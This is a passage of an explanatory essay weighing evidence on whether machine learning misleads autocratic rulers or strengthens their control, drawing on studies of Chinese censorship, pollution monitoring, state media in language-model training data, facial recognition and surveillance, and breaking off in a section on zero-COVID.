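# "Spirals of Delusion": does machine learning make autocracies weaker or more dangerous?

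## The 2022 essay and the view it opposed

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that machine learning is more likely to mislead autocratic rulers than to help them govern. As rulers come to rely on it, they wrote, it will repeat the rulers' own prejudices back to them as if they were facts, and the rulers will make worse decisions at home and abroad. The essay is titled "Spirals of Delusion: How AI Distorts Decision-Making and Makes Dictators More Dangerous".

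An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections and risk punishment for criticizing them openly. China is the essay's main example, and Russia is a secondary one. Farrell and colleagues argued that AI would change China and the United States themselves more than the rivalry between them. They disagreed with most discussion of AI and world politics at the time, which treated the technology as a race between the two countries.

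### Machine learning and feedback loops

Machine learning is a set of statistical methods that find patterns in data and use them to predict or classify new cases. For example, a video site records what millions of people watched and for how long. When someone finishes a clip about baking bread, a program estimates how long they would watch each of the other clips and shows the ones with the highest estimates. It raises its estimates for similar clips if the viewer watches one to the end, and lowers them if the viewer leaves. Engineers built the program to increase the number of minutes watched, which is called its objective function. That number doesn't measure whether a clip is true or good for the viewer.

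The program also creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. If the program shows a viewer only bread clips, the viewer's record will contain only bread clips, and the program can't learn from that record that the viewer likes jazz.

The loop does little harm with bread, but Farrell and colleagues borrow a more harmful example, about policing, from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Suppose people in two districts break the law equally often, but officers have patrolled one district twice as heavily, so its arrest record is twice as long. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests will send two thirds of the officers to that district. Those officers make two thirds of the arrests, so next year's data have the same two-to-one ratio and the prediction looks correct. The mistake will never show up in more data of this kind.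 If the department instead sends all its spare officers to whichever district ranks highest, the gap grows. Farrell (2025), in *AI as Governance*, acknowledges that some criminologists think people exaggerate this danger, though they accept that there are real questions of fairness and accuracy.

Breaking such a loop requires information from outside it, such as a survey of crime victims, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, and autocracies have few of these sources.

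### The dictator's information problem

A ruler who cannot lose an election still needs to know whether policies work and how angry people are. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes two conflicting goals. The ruler censors and punishes to stop opponents, often frustrated members of the ruling class, from organizing. The ruler also wants to know what citizens really think, because hidden anger can turn a small protest into the fall of a government, as happened in East Germany and Tunisia. But people who fear punishment keep quiet, so the ruler doesn't learn the opinions that matter most. This trade-off, called the dictator's information problem, explains why some governments run opinion polls that only officials can see, or jail critics while inviting petitions.

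Officials also hide information from their superiors. For decades, China's central government monitored the provinces using a few statistics, above all GDP, and promoted local leaders whose regions grew fast. According to Farrell and colleagues, local officials often doctored the figures, or chased quick growth and left the debt and pollution to their successors.

The essay's other case is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting disease. When a new illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned of a "SARS-like" contagion and who died of the disease in February 2020. They also kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended.

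Both examples concern the condition of the data before any algorithm uses them, not what the algorithm then does. Wuhan can even support the opposing view, because the reporting system there did not break down; people bypassed it. A supporter of automated government could reply that hospital records should go to Beijing automatically, without passing through local officials.

### Harari, Lee and the case for centralized data

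The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known argument of this type in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an article for *The Atlantic*. Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. In the twentieth century this concentration was a handicap because nobody at the center could process so much information in time, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. He argues that machine learning removes that limit and also rewards whoever has the most data. A government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people should therefore end up with better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. For example, a state that ordered everyone to hand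 over their DNA and health data would gain an immense lead in genetics. The dictatorships' old handicap "may become their decisive advantage", though Harari grants that other inventions could push the opposite way.

Harari also expected much closer control of individuals. Sensors in a compulsory bracelet might reveal which North Koreans felt anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un, and programs that could identify people's fears and cravings might steer them without force. He also cites the case of a Palestinian laborer who, in October 2017, posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the caption as "hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him once they noticed the error. Harari uses the episode to illustrate how far surveillance reaches, but it illustrates equally well how a machine can flag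 an innocent man and leave people to correct the mistake.

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, made a commercial version of the case. "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC," he told an audience at Stanford, according to Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* He reasoned that the big scientific breakthroughs had already been made, so the contest was now to build products quickly, which required only competent young engineers and a lot of data. At a conference in Singapore, Asia House reported, he said China had ten times America's volume of takeout meals and fifty times its volume of mobile payments, but conceded that a way of training AI on less data would cancel China's advantage.

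Lee's data are mostly purchases and clicks. Hardly anyone has a political reason to fake a noodle order, so Lee could be right about shopping and lending while Farrell and colleagues are right about public opinion. (As a business forecast it had not come true by early 2025, when The Wire China found American companies well ahead in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.)

Harari's argument is harder to dismiss because it is about government. The disagreement is about what held Soviet planners back. Faster computers would solve the problem if the planners had too much information to process, but not if factory managers and citizens had good reasons to lie, because the computers would be processing the same lies. Presumably both problems played a part, and the mixture varies with the task. A tax office matching bank records is close to the case Harari describes, while a ministry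 trying to gauge anger about a lockdown is closer to Farrell's.

### From a blog post to *Foreign Affairs*

Farrell's side of the argument began as "Seeing Like a Finite State Machine", a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber on November 25, 2019. He called it "no more than a plausible conjecture". Farrell was arguing against an increasingly firm opinion in Washington that mass data collection and repression would strengthen each other until China became a supremely efficient tyranny. He suggested that the weaknesses of the two might reinforce each other instead.

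The post's title adapts *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 book by the political scientist James Scott. Scott argues that governments sort people into standard categories and redraw cities as grids to make their societies easier to see, then blunder because this simplified picture leaves out things that matter. Farrell thought machine learning could repeat this. Biased data would lead to bad decisions, which would shape the next round of data, and faith in the leader's ideology would combine with faith in the technology, leaving nobody in a position to object. The post predicted harsher discrimination against groups such as the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwestern China. It also predicted planning failures that would be less visible than those in Scott's book and perhaps more damaging to the regime for that reason.

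Both harms fall inside the autocracy. *The Skynet That Failed* (2019), a reply posted a week later, endorsed Farrell's reasoning and added a worry that China's machinery would also make military crises with the West harder to manage. It argued that Soviet weakness had been as dangerous to the West as Soviet strength. The reply openly acknowledges that this too was conjecture.

By 2022 the argument had gained two co-authors, including Wallace, who had written a book on how autocracies produce and use data. The 2019 post had already contrasted autocracies with democracies, where the victims of a biased system can mobilize against it. "Spirals of Delusion" extended that comparison by discussing how disinformation spoils feedback in democracies, and it added a warning about danger abroad. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

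1. Every government needs feedback. It enacts policies and then has to find out whether they worked.
2. Democracies get feedback from elections, opposition parties, a free press and protest. Autocracies suppress these, so their rulers see poorly.
3. Machine learning looks like a substitute. It promises to tell rulers what people want without the risk of asking them openly.
4. The systems learn from data that the regime has already distorted: doctored statistics, guarded speech, arrest records that reflect police prejudice. The leader's ideology also influences which objective functions officials choose and how they read the results.
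5. The output therefore tends to agree with what the rulers already believed, and when they act on it they produce more data of the same sort.
6. Autocracies have few independent critics who could interrupt this loop.
7. So the more an autocracy relies on machine learning, the less its rulers understand. Bad policy follows, then resentment and unrest, and possibly reckless decisions that hurt other countries.

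A long record supports the essay's account of how autocracies gather information, but its account of what machine learning adds rests mostly on analogy with hiring and policing software in democracies. The essay comes closest to a direct case with Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi presented as a triumph of big data and AI before admitting that it had flaws. Some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. This is good evidence that the technology did not stop officials from gaming a target, but it doesn't show that the technology made the gaming worse.

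The premise about missing critics also needs qualifying, because China's rulers have other ways of listening. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study which speculated that censors were slow to delete online complaints because the leadership found them useful. The feedback loop works only if machine learning crowds out these channels. Farrell and colleagues plausibly suggest that it could, since software that finds and removes complaints automatically would leave leaders with less to read. But a government that saw the danger could keep running its secret polls alongside the software, and would then be no less informed than before.

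The essay argues that machine learning also damages feedback in democracies, by spreading disinformation and, the authors feared, by letting anyone produce thousands of distinct fake comments on a proposed regulation. But people in a democracy can see more of the damage and fight it. If a hiring algorithm turns away members of one racial group, they can protest and seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy, everyone with the power to correct the same bias may fail to see it.

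"Spirals of Delusion" dismissed Harari's fear of mass manipulation. It argued that algorithms are not very good at getting shoppers to switch between near-identical products, so they are probably worse at changing political convictions. That inference drew on the advertising and recommendation systems of the time, and it does not carry over easily to chatbots that can argue with a person at length.

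### Three claims in one

The essay concludes that machine learning misinforms autocratic rulers (the information claim), that this undermines their regimes (the weakness claim), and that it makes those regimes more dangerous to others (the danger claim). The essay derives the weakness and danger claims from the information claim, but each of the three could be true or false regardless of the others, so they need separate testing.

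Bad information doesn't necessarily bring down an autocracy, and an autocracy can be dangerous whether its information is good or bad. Famine killed some 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961, while provincial officials withheld accurate statistics. The rulers were about as badly informed as rulers can be, yet the Communist Party still governs. A reader commenting under Farrell's 2023 post objected similarly that the party has lasted since 1949 because of a loyal elite and its close tie to the army, and has never needed especially good data on what people think. Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which the essay attributes to a false picture of Ukrainian morale and Russian strength, was a catastrophe for Ukraine, whatever it does to the Russian regime. And the well-informed dictatorship that Harari imagined might threaten its neighbors because its information is good.

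In the 2023 post, Farrell said that irritation with Harari had motivated the essay and that its boldly stated arguments "are better described as plausibility claims". By 2025 Farrell's position had softened further. Farrell still called Harari's 2018 picture overblown, but allowed that AI may help autocrats sift vast quantities of data even as it may reinforce their biases, and complained that there was far too little research on the question. On both occasions Farrell singled out one exception, a study by Eddie Yang that tested a narrower form of the information claim on Chinese social media posts.

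## The case that machine learning misleads rulers

Yang's study tests one link in a longer chain of errors. A hypothetical case illustrates the whole chain. A provincial government wants to predict which of its counties are heading for unrest, so it trains a program on official reports, social media posts and police records.

County officials want promotion, so they report fewer disputes than occur. Residents complain online about potholes but not about the county's party secretary, because they are afraid of the police. A program trained on these reports and posts rates most counties as content. Its engineers also have to choose what to measure, and if the province's leader blames unrest on foreign agitators, they will probably score counties on their foreign contacts and not on unpaid wages. The province then sends extra police to the counties with the highest scores. The extra officers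 record more incidents, and residents become more careful about what they post. Officials elsewhere notice that low numbers keep the inspectors away. All of this affects the data used to train next year's program.

This story contains four errors, each with a different remedy: falsified official figures, self-censorship, an objective chosen to suit the leader, and data that the state's own actions produced. An instrument that officials can't tamper with would deal with falsified figures. Text from people with less to fear, perhaps abroad, would help with self-censorship. Random inspections would expose the distortion that the police deployments caused. A bad objective is harder to fix because the program already does what its owners asked for, so better data won't help and somebody has to tell the leader that the objective is wrong.

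Most of this is much older than computers. Even in the anti-poverty campaign in "Spirals of Delusion", officials gamed numerical targets, which they could have done just as well with paper ledgers. The essay gives no case in which a program learned from the falsified results and then guided the next round of policy.

### The patrol example in numbers

Machine learning most plausibly adds to one kind of error, the distortion caused by the state's own actions. Suppose officers find 10 offences per 100 days of patrol in both district A and district B, but the old records show 12 offences in A and 10 in B. Each week, the police department's program assigns all 100 available patrol-days to the district with more recorded offences. In the first week that is A, where officers find 10 more offences. The record is then 22 to 10, so A gets all the patrols again the following week. After ten weeks the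 record is 112 to 10, and A appears to have 92% of the crime.

The department could catch the mistake with a number it already has, the days its officers spent in each place. If the old records came from 120 patrol-days in A and 100 in B, the totals after ten weeks are these:

| District | Recorded offences | Patrol-days | Offences per 100 patrol-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 1,120 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 10 |

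The rates are equal, so the program has no reason to prefer A. But B's rate rests entirely on old patrols. If offending there doubled, the department wouldn't find out, because no officer has visited for ten weeks. It therefore also needs to send some patrols at random. If it assigns 20 of the weekly 100 patrol-days by lot, B gets about 10 of them and its officers find about one offence a week. Should offending double, they will find two, and within a few months the change will stand out from chance. (Random patrols alone would not be enough. On raw totals, A would still lead by about 102 to 20 after ten weeks.)

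Ensign and colleagues formalized this argument in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They used a mathematical model to show why the loop drives the program's predictions away from the true crime rates, and how a department can adjust the data it feeds the program so that its predictions match those rates. They also showed that offences reported by residents, rather than discovered by officers on patrol, weaken the loop but can't remove it without such an adjustment.

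The loop therefore depends on the lack of an independent check, but in this example a check would take only a statistician, a log of patrols, and permission to send a few officers where the program would not send them. It would not take a free press or an opposition party, which is a problem for the essay because its argument relies heavily on the absence of independent critics. The essay's defenders could reply that permission is hard to get, since a random check on whether Uyghur neighborhoods really are more dangerous than others might produce an answer that no police chief wants to report to superiors.

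### Yang's test of censorship software

Self-censorship is harder to correct, and it has been studied in an experiment. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem". People under repression keep quiet or say things in public that they don't privately believe (preference falsification), so their posts contain less of the information a program needs. Yang argues that the more repression there is, the worse AI will perform as a tool of repression.

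Farrell describes how Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Yang scored the posts with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the methods of real censors. AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, and even less accurate in political crises. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people reveal their true preferences during such crises.

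Yang then tried two remedies. Training the model on more data from the censored Chinese internet made a negligible difference, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users on similar subjects improved its accuracy significantly.

The source of the data could matter more than the quantity, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one Weibo post in 10,000 asks for a local official to resign, and that none calls for a march, because everyone who might write such a post is too frightened. Ten million posts give the program 1,000 calls for a resignation, and a hundred million give it 10,000, but neither collection includes any calls to march. When a crisis comes and people start writing those, the program has had no examples to learn from, although Twitter users had been posting them all along.

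The foreign data are an imperfect substitute, because the coded language people use on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble what Chinese speakers write on Western platforms (Carnegie Endowment commentary, 2026). Still, the data help censors in Beijing do their job better, so the censors depend in part on people elsewhere being able to speak freely.

Yang's result is good evidence about censorship, but it doesn't directly show that machine learning misinforms rulers. He measured how accurately software identifies sensitive posts, not what any ruler believed or decided. A less accurate censorship program might even leave the ruler better informed, because officials can read the angry posts it misses, though those posts could also lead to protests. To conclude from Yang's finding that rulers are misled, one has to assume that programs for gauging public opinion learn from the same limited posts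 and fail in a similar way. That seems likely, since no program can count opinions that people never wrote down, but the experiment doesn't test it. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, argues that authoritarian politics both enhance and constrain the usefulness of AI for repression.

### Polls, petitions and sensors

Autocracies do not suppress everything they could, so they may still get some correction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens such regimes less by criticizing them than by showing people that others share their views, which makes it possible to act together. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China's central government preserves the internet as a source of information for itself while stopping people from using it to liberate themselves. If so, the data are poorer on some subjects than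 on others. Beijing may learn a good deal from the internet about bad roads and corrupt mayors, but much less about who would join a protest, which is what it most wants to predict.

Secret polls and petitions fill part of this gap. A poll of randomly chosen households works rather like the random patrol, because it reaches people the state would otherwise hear nothing from. Keeping the results secret also stops unhappy people from learning how many others are unhappy. But respondents don't know who will read their answers, and may praise the government for the same reason people do on Weibo. Petitions are more like the residents' crime reports, because they give the state real information, but only from people who dare to sign their names.

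Physical measurements don't depend on frightened respondents, and China's air-pollution monitors are the best-documented case. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, and submit them to the central authorities, who did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number, and it had a motive to do so because Beijing had made cleaner air a target that affected officials' careers. From about 2013 the government connected the monitors to a network that sent readings to the center in real time. Large differences between readings from neighboring stations set off an alert.

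In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues compared reported pollution just before and just after each city automated its monitoring, using 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. In an earlier working paper, they put the rise at 35 micrograms per cubic meter and calculated the percentage from the average after automation, 99.5. The rise was larger as a percentage of the lower figures that officials had been reporting.

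Satellite measurements showed no jump on the day of the switch, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The PM10 equipment and method also stayed the same. The pattern extended beyond a few cities. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) notes that the estimates were positive in more than 70% of the cities, though only 33 were statistically significant. Underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held under several other ways of accounting for the weather.

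This supports Harari's side. Dishonest subordinates had created a serious information problem for the central government, and automation greatly reduced it. It is weaker evidence for machine learning, because the main advance was connecting instruments directly to the ministry, and because people, unlike soot, change their behavior when the state starts measuring them.

Outsiders also helped bring about the reform by providing an independent check on official statistics. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began tweeting hourly readings of finer particles. These were typically higher than the official ones, and the public began to doubt the government's numbers.

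Local governments then apparently found a way around the new system. In late 2016 the central government put six private firms in charge of running about 1,500 stations that local governments had run. Lin Yang (2026), in a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, summarizes what Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye found. Local governments gave a disproportionate share of other contracts to whichever firm ran the monitors in their city. After they signed these contracts, the ground readings fell but the satellite measurements didn't. Fisman and his coauthors roughly estimate that this collusion undid 65–130% of the reform's gains in the affected cities.

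Lin Yang, who did not write the Weibo study, was only partly persuaded. The satellite data cover squares about 10 kilometers wide, which is too coarse to distinguish a faked reading from a factory that moved a few kilometers away from the monitor. A city might also hire the same firm for convenience. Even if the firms were corrupt, local governments now had to pay for manipulation that used to be free. The manipulation in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, is not in doubt. People there blocked the monitors' air inlets and sprayed water on the sensors, lowering readings by 30–50%. The authorities detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former director, Zhang Wenqing, to two years in prison.

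In Linfen, an autocracy corrected its officials vigorously. Beijing wanted to know the truth about the air and had the power to punish those who hid it. The essay's argument is stronger when the leader holds the mistaken belief, because there is no one above the leader to order an inspection.

### Language models and state media

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text from around the world. This might help with the shortage that Eddie Yang found, since a model trained on exiles' posts will have learned from many calls to march. Yang (2024) agrees in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that data from free countries could improve censorship. But more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a model learns its Chinese largely from an internet that the government manages.

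Waight, Yang and colleagues measured this influence in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched a large public collection of training text for long overlaps with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

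To test how such text affects a model, they further trained Llama 2, an open model originally trained on relatively little Chinese text, on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000 articles, it called China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

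Commercial models behave as one would expect if state media had influenced them too. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt kinder to China's government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 other countries, models tended to favor a government more in its own language when the country's press was less free. Companies keep their training data secret, so the link between state media and commercial models remains an inference, though it fits all six studies in the paper. The published results come from models that are now essentially retired, but the researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings held when they repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5.

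Chinese models have a further problem, because the law requires their makers to restrict political content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. DeepSeek, the newest Chinese model in the test, refused about 36% of the time and was completely inaccurate in about 22% of its responses. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

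Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin mattered much more than the language of the question, and that the gap narrowed on less sensitive subjects. Both findings suggest deliberate restriction more than a side effect of Chinese training data, although the study can't prove that regulation was the cause.

The refusals are probably the smaller problem for the rulers themselves, because a government that makes companies censor their public chatbots could order an uncensored version for its own staff. The slant from training text is harder to remove, and Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers can't easily do it without damaging the model. An official who asks in Chinese how well the country's institutions work may therefore get the government's own press releases, reworded as a neutral assessment. That is closer to the essay's picture of prejudice returning as fact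 than anything its authors could point to in 2022. But neither study covered officials' use of these systems, and an official who distrusted the answer could ask again in English or try a foreign model.

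## The case that AI strengthens autocratic control

A ruler can be badly wrong about public opinion and still stay in power. In a city of a million people, a ruler might think 90% are content when the true figure is 40%. Most of the 600,000 unhappy people will stay at home unless somebody organizes a march and they expect others to join. If software can identify the twenty people likely to organize one, and the police visit all twenty beforehand, no march takes place and the ruler's mistake does little to weaken the regime.

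This argument is harder to rebut than Harari's 2018 claim that central governments would process information better, because it could hold even if Farrell and colleagues are entirely right about public opinion. The technology only has to find likely opponents often enough to make other people afraid to join them.

Machines may also make rulers less dependent on their own subordinates. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, made this point to Truex in 2026, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Before AI, she said, governments could watch only as many people as their human monitors could cover, and those monitors had to be recruited, trained and supervised. Human monitors also have personal incentives that a program lacks. An informer, for example, may protect a cousin or denounce a rival. (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also worries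 that machines won't refuse cruel orders as people sometimes do.) Roberts thought this account was incomplete, because people learn how the state is watching them and change what they do.

The economics writer Noah Smith built a theory of world politics on similar fears in Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, written in late 2020 and republished three years later. He argued that social media makes protests easy to organize everywhere, so the contest between great powers may depend on which government can outlast unrest at home. Autocracies can suppress social media with censors and propagandists, and can use AI to watch individuals. His main example, taken from *The Atlantic*, was Xinjiang, where phone apps searched Uyghurs' chats for Quran verses and cameras matched their faces at checkpoints. But Smith wrote in capital letters that he did not believe the theory was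 true, only that he couldn't dismiss it. He pointed to how quiet China and Russia seemed, but they would seem quiet whether people were content, frightened or waiting.

### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether the technology reduces unrest. It matches 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 to nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition firms. The episodes include protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts, and come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

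They first showed that unrest leads police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures typically vary, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to measure whether AI reduces protest. If police buy AI where there is trouble, the places with the most AI may also have the most protests, and a simple comparison would make the technology look useless. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which police don't control. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people elsewhere protest too. The economists used 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere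 that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. Then they checked whether weather equally favorable to protest led to less unrest where police had already accumulated more AI.

Weather favorable to unrest had less effect where police had more AI. Where police had an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favorable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. When police had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

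The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies that the true reduction from AI could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so prefectures that bought more might also have had more capable governments or harsher police. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside the security services had no significant effect, and that accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. These checks make it likely that police AI itself caused some of the reduction, though they can't rule out every other tactic that the same police adopted at the same time.

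It is less clear what happened to the people who did not protest. They may have given up, or they may be as angry as before and better at hiding it. The data do not show which, and both could be true in the same city. If the anger remains, Beijing also loses information, since a protest at least shows which mayor people hate. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

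### Surveillance and arrests

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) predicted that digital surveillance would lead governments to arrest more opponents and spend less on keeping everyone else happy. Xu reasoned that a government can please people by building a hospital without knowing who opposes it, but it must identify its opponents to arrest them.

To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different parts of China at different times. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in counties that didn't. The first phase linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and local spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose roughly 4% to 12% more in their counties than elsewhere.

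The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and districts piloted in three waves. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US government commission. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others, a large increase given that the average county detained only 0.13. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that people may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

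Welfare spending grew more slowly where the first phase was complete, as Xu had predicted. But welfare can also be a means of surveillance. According to China Books Review's *Buying time*, Jennifer Pan found that officials give benefits to people who have been in trouble with the government partly as an excuse to check on them.

Xu's results support the claim that surveillance helps a state find people to arrest. They don't show that those people would otherwise have caused unrest, and much of the system involved little machine learning. For example, when a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop the journey. This required only a list of names and a connection to the ticket office. Xu also concedes that arrests might eventually make people hide their opinions more carefully, which would bring back the dictator's information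 problem.

### Control alongside innovation

One old reason to expect autocracies to fall behind is that the repression protecting a ruler also stifles the economy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called this the king's dilemma. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, argues in Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) that China found a way around it. The Communist Party invested in education, let scientists and businesspeople travel, welcomed foreign investment, and tolerated private companies and media under its supervision. It also replaced much open violence with quieter, more selective repression, which Lind thinks increasingly relies on algorithms. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of Germany and Japan.

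*AI-tocracy* describes a specific mechanism for this. Police contracts can give firms money and a great deal of data; one system in Heilongjiang province had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about five of these extra products were for commercial customers. The firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency. The economists found no sign that firms without contracts did worse as a result.

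So spending on repression can fund innovation, at least in facial recognition. The study counted new products and major upgrades, most of which were small advances, and it could not show whether other fields of AI lost talent or money as a result. Most of its data also predate the boom in language models, for which footage of faces is much less useful.

Lind's own claims are fairly modest. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, she said that the Chinese approach deliberately gives up some growth for control. She thought autocracies had shown no disadvantage in AI, but that it was too early to judge the technology. She also credits the supervised civic groups with helping the party notice problems and adjust its policies. In her account, the regime still has to pay attention to what its citizens think, and doing so is part of what makes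 its authoritarianism "smart".

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the main reply to the case for control in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the cutoff is low, the police harass many innocent people (false positives) and make new enemies, but if it is high, they miss real opponents (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they expect regimes to swing between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then abruptly loosening it.

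The problem is worse because serious opponents are rare. In their example, a million people include ten real threats. If the system is right 99% of the time about both threats and non-threats, it flags nearly all ten threats, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. They are right that some trade-off remains as long as the system is imperfect, but the size of the problem depends on how many mistakes it makes. The table varies only the share of innocent people flagged.

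| Innocent people flagged | False alarms | Real threats flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 10 | 9% |

At 0.01%, the police have about 110 people to investigate, and one in eleven is a real threat. Most detectives would be delighted with a list like that. Even the 10,000 might be manageable. If checking each alert took an hour, five officers could finish in a working year, or sixty if the system produced a new list every month. (An hour may well be too little to find out what somebody is planning.)

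Anastasopoulos and Lian have stronger arguments than the arithmetic for doubting that any system could reach 0.01% without missing most of the opponents. People leave their phones at home or switch to coded language once they know what the software looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. Yang's experiment, in which censorship software got worse as repression increased, supports this doubt. With ten known opponents in a million people, engineers have very few cases to learn from. The group also changes, because someone with no political history can become an opponent in a week.

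Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognizing people the state already suspects, but they doubt it can predict which of millions of ordinary citizens will become threats. Most of the evidence that AI strengthens control concerns recognition, the easier task. Golden Shield followed people on a list, and facial recognition matches faces to names. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because an autocracy can use AI effectively against known activists and still fail to foresee threats from other citizens.

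Jennifer Pan doubts that false positives trouble the Chinese government much. She told Truex that officials will tolerate many of them, even to the point of mass internment, to avoid missing anyone. She thinks a backlash depends on how many people the mistakes affect and whether everyone else feels they benefit, for example from less street crime. If she is right, the regime can choose the error that hurts it less, and the harm falls mostly on the innocent people it flags.

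Deterrence can also survive false alarms. In the example above, a quiet citizen has a 1% chance of being flagged and an active opponent has a 99% chance, so keeping quiet is still much safer. Deterrence would weaken if opponents learned to evade the system and their risk fell towards that of quiet citizens.

### Zero-COVID as a test

Both sides cite China's pandemic controls. For nearly three years the government tried to eliminate the virus with lockdowns, mass quarantine and a health code on each person's phone. A green code allowed people to move around, while a red one could confine them to their homes. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the system sent some people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

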